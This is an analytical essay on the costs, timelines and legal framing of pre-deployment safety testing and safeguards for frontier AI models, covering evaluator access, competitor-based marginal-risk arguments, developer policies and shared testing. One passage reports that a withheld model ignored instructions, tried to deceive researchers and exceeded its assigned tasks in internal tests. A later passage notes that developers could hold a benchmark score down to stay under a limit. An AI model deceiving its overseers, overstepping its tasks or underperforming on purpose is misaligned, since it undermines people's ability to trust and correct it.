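Developers often give outside evaluators very little time. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to help collect published figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and spot-checked them. METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks in 2025. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio spent eight days on GPT-5.5. All three periods are shorter than the 20 business days in the EU code. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. Some evaluators also told Axios that they had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

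Twenty business days of testing can delay a release by less than that, because evaluators can start on earlier versions during training. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that they should, because a misaligned model can do harm before its release. The delay caused by testing is the time that remains after the developer has done everything it can in parallel.

Delays are much longer when a test finds a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI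 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers had to wait for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on November 17.

A delay prompted by test findings should not count against testing if the findings were right, because the model's faults caused the delay and the tests only revealed them in time. A delay does count against testing if the tests take time and find nothing, or if they raise a false alarm.

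Safeguards also have costs, which can be larger than those of testing. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% to the computing it covers. If a developer spent $500 million on monitored computing, the monitoring would cost another $100 million, as much as the deep programme. The developer would also pay for monitoring on every new run, but for a pre-release test only once per model. OpenAI acknowledged that stronger security for its research caused "great cost and delays". An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the first Astra model had been delayed by some weeks because of further safety work and the pause after the breach.

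Safety restrictions can also harm the public. When OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities, it admitted that this would stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to find and fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Those organisations remain exposed to attacks for longer, a loss that doesn't appear in OpenAI's accounts.

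### Whose losses each approach counts

| Approach | Costs it counts | Costs it tends to leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand formula | Everything society gives up, including benefits to outsiders | None in principle, though a court may see mainly the developer's costs |
| Gross disproportion | The company's money, time and trouble, with less weight than safety | What the company can afford, and probably what the public loses by waiting |
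| EU proportionality | The provider's resources, intrusion into its business and disruption for users | Harm to outsiders during a test |
| Precaution, EU version | The consequences of acting and of not acting, with health ahead of money | None in principle |
| Capability thresholds | None once a model has crossed the line | All of them, unless someone considered them when setting the line |

Whether the Hand formula requires deep testing can depend on whether we count the developer's loss or society's. Suppose $90 million of the deep programme's cost is profit the developer loses through delay, and $60 million of that goes to rivals whose models serve the customers almost as well. The programme still costs the developer $100 million, but it costs society only about $40 million. Moving from standard to deep testing then costs society $35 million instead of $95 million, and the Hand formula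 requires it once *p* exceeds about 1 in 69,000, rather than 1 in 25,000. When a developer complains about lost sales, a regulator should therefore ask where those sales went.

### Small developers

Mougan and colleagues say a regulator should judge the burden of an evaluation relative to the provider's size and capacity. The EU code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, which may be exempt from some reporting duties. Anthropic also thinks that whoever decides which developers must analyse their risks should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work.

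Relief of this kind has a good purpose. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over many products, while a start-up might have to take engineers off its only model. If the rules drive small developers out, the few large companies left will face less competition and perhaps less scrutiny from people who understand the technology.

A small budget does not make a developer's model less dangerous to the people who could die in an epidemic. British regulators accept this principle and hold companies of every size to the same standard. A small company is also less able to pay for the harm. It is therefore much easier to justify excusing small companies from paperwork than from testing. A start-up could reasonably file a shorter report on its virology tests, but it should still run them if its model is as capable as a large company's.

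This conflict will be rare at the frontier, because few small companies can afford to train such models. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, which is probably low for today's largest runs. Standard testing, at $5 million, would add 5% to 10% to that. The deep programme could double or triple the bill, so a small developer would have reason to object. Public money or shared laboratories could cover part of the programme, so the model would still be tested.

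Mougan and colleagues add that constraints deserve less weight if the provider created them itself. A company might announce a launch date and then object that there is no time for outside evaluators, or spend its whole budget on training and then say it cannot afford the tests. If such excuses were accepted, companies could reduce their duties by planning badly.

### When a rival would release anyway

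Under the Hand formula, a precaution is worth only the harm it prevents. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, a developer may argue that testing its own model carefully would prevent no harm.

The argument depends on marginal risk, the difference a model makes to risk compared with a baseline, such as a world that already has its rivals' models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defends this measure for models with published weights. A release that only copies abilities people can already get cheaply adds little danger. The framework would therefore reserve the most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed models, and allow simpler evaluation for those well below that level.

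This is sensible when the earlier model is available and can't be recalled. Suppose *p* would be 1 in 10,000 if the developer's model were the only one of its kind, but the release adds only 1 in 200,000 because a similar model is already free to download. The step to deep testing would then cost $95 million and prevent about $12 million of expected harm, while standard testing would still be worth its cost. But the developer needs evidence that the two models are similar, and the framework acknowledges that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

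Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its own promises in 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping its models' absolute risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that the total risk from all developers matters most to society. If one developer paused to add protections while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world "less safe". Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

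*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this account. In its two-player race, unsafe development was faster but riskier, and falling behind drove people towards it. The players risked their own rewards, but companies would impose much of the danger on strangers, which might restrain them even less.

The argument is stronger for a long pause than for a testing programme. In August 2026, OpenAI halted some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold for longer. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still released Astra on September 3 and remained at the frontier. A leading developer can evidently take a few weeks for caution without losing its position, though this is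 little evidence about a year-long pause. Developers can reply that they now release models so often that six weeks of testing might take up most of the time between versions.

### What Anthropic promises if others are careful

Anthropic's policy now includes commitments that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its automated-research threshold.

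| Situation | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it has one or loses its significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
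| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The policy also requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and continues partly because its own share is small, it must describe its rivals' abilities and protections, explain how comparing itself with them affected its decision, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve.

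The table omits the situation that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers most likely, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with weaker protections and no significant lead over that competitor. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. He also objects that the policy doesn't require anyone to approve the safety argument before a release, and that Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument. The policy does say that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but outsiders can't check whether it has done so.

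GovAI's analysts are more sympathetic. They note that Anthropic's promise to pause was never unconditional, because the old policy already let it lower its protections if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The main change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if others are careful or far behind, whereas it used to start with strong protections and relax them if others were careless. The analysts prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody will keep, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

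### How small shares add up

Suppose each new model is 20% riskier than the riskiest one already available. No single increase looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is about six times as high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warns that it may go unnoticed if every developer compares its model with the latest ones. A fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, would reveal the increase.

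Developers can also use one another as an excuse to release. If three companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own restraint would change little, because attackers could use the other two models. All three then release, although together they could have prevented the danger by holding back. Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, allows for such reasoning. Version 3.0 of its framework lets the company use marginal risk relative to competitors to justify a release, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

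A developer rarely knows how well a rival has protected an unreleased model, which makes the excuse easier to abuse, and it has a commercial reason to assume the worst. GovAI's analysts warned that keeping the old promise with its escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic still has some of that incentive, but it must explain its comparison with rivals in public.

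### Would the law accept the excuse?

In negligence law, the excuse would do little to show the developer was careful. Since the case of the tugs without radios, courts have refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. The developer might do better to argue that its carelessness made no difference because the attacker would have used another model. But a court would be reluctant to accept that argument if the attacker actually used this developer's model. Courts also make exceptions to the requirement that carelessness made a difference when two careless people each do enough to cause a harm, such as by starting separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Otherwise each could blame the other and the victim would get nothing.

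Under EU proportionality, the developer would have to argue that an order to test is unsuitable or unbalanced because the danger would remain. The companies in *Fedesa* argued similarly that a hormone ban would encourage a black market, and they lost. A measure can contribute to its aim without removing the whole danger. The argument is also weaker within the EU because the AI Act's duties apply to every provider that puts such a model on the European market. A developer would have a much stronger complaint if the Commission ordered deep testing of its model but none of a comparable one.

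The argument about rivals is more useful under the EU version of precaution. Because the authority has to examine the consequences of acting, it should ask whether delaying one developer would let a less careful one take the market. If the evidence supports that worry, the authority could extend the order to the rival or let the developer release in stages. It shouldn't just drop the order, since two untested models may give attackers more opportunities than one. Under strong precaution, the argument would fail altogether, because a developer can't show that its model is safe by pointing to a rival's dangerous model.

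### Common rules and shared tests

A common rule solves part of the problem because no developer has to act alone. Suppose the same three companies face a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, with an expected harm of $1 billion, as long as at least one of their models lacks safeguards. If only one company tests its model, attackers use the other two models and the testing prevents none of that harm.

If a rule makes all three companies run deep testing, they spend $300 million in total. If their models share the same danger and the programmes succeed or fail independently, all three detect the danger 51% of the time. When they do, safeguards on all three models remove 80% of the risk, so testing lowers expected harm by about $410 million overall. Testing is therefore worthwhile for the group, even though it was pointless for each company alone. The rule also makes testing less costly to each developer,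 because customers can't switch to a rival that skipped it.

Sharing results would work even better in this example. If a danger found in one model led all three companies to add safeguards, a single deep programme would prevent $640 million of expected harm for $100 million. Real models differ, so each would still need checks for its own dangers. But companies could at least share the cost of developing tests. If five developers split the bill for 20 unpublished software flaws, each developer would pay $200,000 to $400,000.

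Hugging Face complains that developers, academics and auditors now pay for the same evaluations repeatedly because they publish only a final score. It recommends releasing detailed results in a standard format, and estimates that using each costly result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks. This is good advice for ordinary tests, but detailed results on dangerous abilities might help attackers or leak into the training of later models, so developers would have to limit who sees them. If every company relied on the same test, they would also all miss whatever it fails to detect.

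The cost of testing also depends on when it is done. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that evaluating new abilities thoroughly and promptly may cost millions of dollars a year, but that the same abilities soon become much cheaper to run. Waiting would save money on tests but give more people cheap access to an ability before anyone had measured the danger. A shared fund could pay for the expensive first round of tests.

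Shared insurance could give rivals another reason to care about one another's testing. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. Each owner would then share in the others' losses, as American reactor operators do. Such an insurer couldn't pay for the disaster in the worked case, but it could refuse to cover a member that barely tested.

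### Limits agreed between laboratories

Companies could also agree among themselves without waiting for legislators. By August 2026, the frontier developers had signed a joint letter on "pacing the frontier", though Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A firmer agreement could cap model capabilities and let developers raise the cap only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

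This would address much of Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, since everyone would stop at the same point. It would also give testing a clear purpose, because a developer would need evidence about its safeguards before it could continue. Choosing what to measure is difficult. The computing power used in training is easy to count but, as with the legal thresholds, is only a crude guide to danger. A benchmark score is a better guide, but developers could train their models to do well on it, or hold the score down to stay under the limit. Either measure could still serve as a first screen if developers also agreed to test dangerous abilities directly.

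An agreement also doesn't bind companies that don't sign it, and competitors that jointly hold back their products may break competition law. Governments would probably have to approve the limits, and could then extend them to every company. Somebody independent would also have to check the measurements, because a company that secretly exceeded a limit would gain most when its rivals had stopped.
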